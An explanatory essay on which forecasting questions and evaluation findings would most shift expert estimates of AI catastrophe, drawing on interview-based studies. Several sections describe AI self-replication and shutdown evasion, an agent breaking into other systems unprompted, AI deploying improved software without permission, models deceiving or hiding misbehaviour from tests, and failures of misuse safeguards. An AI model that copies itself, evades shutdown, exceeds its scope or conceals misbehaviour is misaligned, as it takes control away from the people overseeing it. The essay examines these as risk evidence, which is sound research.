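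Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. Three were those on 4% US growth, required testing and published demonstrations of instrumental goals (aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any other goal). The other three were whether AI would write published review articles and hit apps by itself, whether Democrats and Republicans would divide sharply over AI, and whether scientists in other fields would expect intelligent agents to pursue instrumental goals.

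Participants dismissed these questions for different reasons. Many saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some noted that the US economy had grown by over 4% a year in the late 1990s. The concerned group would have learned little from a testing requirement, since its median member already thought one was 80% likely.

Much faster growth would be more surprising, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. For the median concerned participant, the question of whether the world economy would grow by over 15% in any year before 2070 scored 8.93% of the maximum, higher than any question resolving by 2030. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried after such growth, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI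 was close.

The group medians also understate how much individuals expected to learn. If each participant could have one question answered, the median value of their choices would be 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. But participants would choose different questions, so no single test would be that informative for everyone.

### Asking experts for better questions

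To find more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues held individual, hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, as part of a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change the estimate substantially. Most interviews followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs, which the researchers drew as a "conditional tree" with a branch for each answer. They offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

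A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 11 for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question, and they later added two more. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. These five scored highest with the superforecasters:

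| Event | Deadline | Mean share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge the world's response ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their savings, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs ("administrative disempowerment") | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
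| Developers disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts think small groups could eventually make an extinction-level pathogen at low cost | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best popular question, about whether an effort to align very powerful AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

Interviews may explain only part of the ninefold difference, because the researchers had already filtered the 75 questions. As a check, they included two questions drawn at random from those ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, while the ten popular questions averaged 0.12%. So an unfiltered interview question might be no better than a popular one.

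The ranking is also fragile. The administrative disempowerment question's 3.55% comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person but averaged about 0.5% for the other seven, three of whom wouldn't have changed their forecasts. The score for the question about a million deaths also relied on one person's strong opinion. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant. The power-seeking question had the most stable rank, beating the other questions about 87% of the time when the researchers resampled the answers.

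These shares are means, so they aren't directly comparable with the medians from the 2023 study. One forecaster who gives a very high share can raise the mean substantially without changing the median. The two studies also aren't independent, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 collaboration.

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 worried experts, with four to six answering each question. Their top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070, at 14.71% of the maximum. It scored only 0.37% for the superforecasters, who on average would have become slightly *less* worried if the answer were yes, perhaps because a world without aligned AGI might have no AGI at all. The experts evidently expected the most informative evidence to come late. For them, questions resolving in 2040 or later averaged 5.9% of the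 maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. Unlike most comparisons in the study, this one was statistically significant.

Several early signs together could still change forecasts substantially. Seven of the superforecasters, who started out skeptical of the risk, gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to the four questions in the table that weren't about revenue. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

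Two of the four events are harms, and those two have the highest scores. A million deaths would be strong evidence about AI, but waiting for it before acting would mean acting far too late. Its score also depends partly on the question's wording. A disaster normally brings some good news, because people may respond to it, but this question counts only disasters after which the response fails.

The same issue came up when a reader, Will Aldred, asked McCaslin and colleagues why the experts would be so much more worried after administrative disempowerment, when a warning might spur leaders to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that very few experts had answered, and that they may have thought this warning wouldn't produce a useful response or would be hard to recover from. Morris added that the concerned group in the 2023 study would have been less worried after two escalating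 disasters, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

### What makes a finding informative

The best findings in both studies suggest four conditions, which also follow from the measures themselves.

One requirement for an informative finding is that the result is uncertain beforehand, because an answer we can already predict with confidence tells us little, on average, about catastrophe. For a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a question with a 1% chance of a yes would provide on average only about 2.5% of the maximum possible information about catastrophe, even if every yes led to one.

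The finding must also be much more common in futures that end in catastrophe than in those that don't. A high likelihood ratio isn't enough. Here are three imaginary findings for someone whose forecast is 5%:

| Finding | Happens in catastrophic futures | Happens in safe futures | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost inevitable | 99% | 95% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
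| Very rare | 2% | 0.1% | 51% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Uncertain | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 9.0% |

The very rare finding has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the uncertain one only 3, but the uncertain one is worth ten times as much in advance. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that different measures of a question's usefulness can rank the same questions differently, and that likelihood ratios ignore the chance that the event will occur.

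People who have to act together also need to agree on what the finding means. Each of the 22 participants might learn a lot from very fast economic growth, for example, but if a government consulted them all, some would say the risk had gone up and others that it had gone down.

Finally, the finding has to come early enough to change a decision. This conflicts with the second condition, because the events that best separate dangerous futures from safe ones are often the early stages of the danger itself. An evaluator should look for the earliest sign whose likelihood still differs substantially between the two.

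Predicting which findings will be informative is hard. Dai and colleagues tested eight AI models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, a model read recent news and proposed a nearer question that should resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers then compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the nearer question's answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after. A single case can't show a question's information value, because only one of its two possible answers happens, but the average price movement on a log scale over many cases estimates it.

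The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, so their questions moved the market little more than an ordinary day's news did. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so newer models may do better. No comparable market exists for catastrophe by 2100. Researchers could instead check which test reports change the weekly forecasts that AI models already make.

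### Five findings evaluators could look for now

The ratings are judgments about how well each of the five findings below meets the four conditions. No study has asked forecasters to compare these findings.

| Finding | Still uncertain? | More common in dangerous futures? | Would people agree on its meaning? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted replication or shutdown evasion outside a test | Yes | Much more | Mostly | Yes, if the first cases are small |
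| Failure of known safeguards | Only for serious failures | Somewhat more | Mostly | Yes |
| Large human uplift in a controlled trial | Yes | Somewhat more, for biological risks | Mostly | Often late |
| Automation of AI research | Less than before | Somewhat more | Only in part | Barely |
| Alignment methods failing as models grow | Yes | Probably much more | Not yet | Yes |

### Replication that nobody asked for

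If an AI system copied itself onto outside machines or evaded shutdown without being told to, it would show a propensity as well as an ability. Blake's objection that evaluators had pressured a model into the behavior wouldn't apply.

Suppose investigators would discover such a case by 2030 in 30% of catastrophic futures and 5% of safe ones. Those figures are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 6. A discovery would raise a forecast of 5% to 24%, while the positive replication test in the earlier example raised it only to 8.1%. The share of maximum would be about 7%, three times the test's. A discovery would also justify immediate restrictions on similar agents already in use, even if people still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

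With the same figures, finding no case lowers the forecast to 3.7%. The change is modest because investigators would also find nothing if a system had hidden successfully. Thorough searches of cloud servers and company networks would make a negative result more reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face has already shown that agents will break into other systems unprompted, so a forecaster who updated on that attack should update less on a later case of self-copying.

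### Safeguards that fail

Forecasts of harm often assume that safeguards will work. The biosecurity experts forecast that if AI helps non-experts make influenza virus, strong safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Someone who accepted those figures and was 80% confident that the safeguards work would put the risk at 0.57%. Learning that they don't work would more than double that estimate, and learning that they do would lower it by about 30%.

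A serious safeguard failure would be something like a small team with no inside knowledge repeatedly getting complete, accurate help from a protected model. One successful trick against one model wouldn't count, because people find such tricks regularly. The safeguards, which the Forecasting Research Institute says included a requirement that developers keep the weights of leading models private, could also fail without an attack. If someone published the weights of an equally capable model, users could run it without the developer's protections.

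A positive result here is unusually useful for decisions because developers learn what to repair. The weight of a negative result depends on the strength of the attempt, so a week of failed attacks by two contractors is little evidence of what a determined group could do in a year.

### Trials with real people

Controlled trials measure something closer to harm than a model's test scores do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

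Active Site's trial in a physical laboratory, by contrast, found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports some smaller benefits. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

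That negative result is weaker than it sounds, because only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, instead of 77, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The models also dated from mid-2025.

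A large positive result would be a strong reason to tighten safeguards, and participants in the later survey by Parry and colleagues said it would more than double their forecasts of an outbreak. A negative result should lower forecasts only for models of about the same ability. Repeating the same tasks with each generation of models, and recording which stages participants complete as well as whether they finish, would probably be more informative than one very large trial, because it would show whether the benefit was growing. All of these findings would provide little evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

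### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, people could have much less time to notice and fix other problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey about this possibility. Some experts believe that automating AI research would lead to an explosion in AI capabilities.

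Whether people would agree on what the automation of AI research means depends on who directs it. One question in the 2023 study was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that was better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. If that happened, all but one participant would have become more worried, and the other wouldn't have changed their forecast. Research automation that humans direct is more ambiguous, since it could also speed up work on safety.

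Going by the median LEAP expert's forecasts, even being certain of rapid AI progress to 2030 would only raise a 5% forecast of catastrophe by 2100 to 10%. Evidence about research automation alone should usually move the forecast less.

Some of this evidence already exists. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. We don't yet know whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it does, developers will need safeguards ready before the next model, and a six-month testing schedule may be too slow. If AI does more and more of the research but progress stops accelerating, perhaps because experiments still take time and computing power, forecasters should move partway back toward the slow scenario.

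### Alignment methods on larger models

Fifteen of the 21 experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed named signs related to alignment as the best warnings of extinction. In the 2023 study, an accepted solution to the alignment problem would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged. One likely reason the skeptic's forecast wouldn't have changed is that experts chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether the solution counted.

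Asking about a complete solution is also of limited use because one is so unlikely by 2030. For a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, gives a complete solution a 5% chance, and would drop to 2% if it came, the question is worth about 1.9% of the maximum. A question about a modest result with a 40% chance of lowering the same forecast to 15% would be worth 3.3%.

A developer could produce a modest result by publishing a prediction that anyone can check. Before training a larger model, it would use smaller ones to predict how often the larger model will deceive people or exceed its instructions. Outside evaluators would then measure how often the model does so in situations it can't easily recognize as tests. This is a proposal, and nobody has shown that such predictions work for the most capable models.

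If the predictions held for several generations in a row, worried forecasters should lower their estimates, and skeptics would have a measurement that didn't depend on the other side's opinion. Some doubt would remain, because a model that had learned to hide its misbehavior could also match a reassuring prediction. OpenAI's recent score of 0.0% on its test of whether models exceed their scope is ambiguous for the same reason. A clear failure would be easier to interpret. If the larger model misbehaved far more often than predicted, the developer would know that its methods were getting worse at controlling its models, and could hold that model back before anyone outside the company used it.
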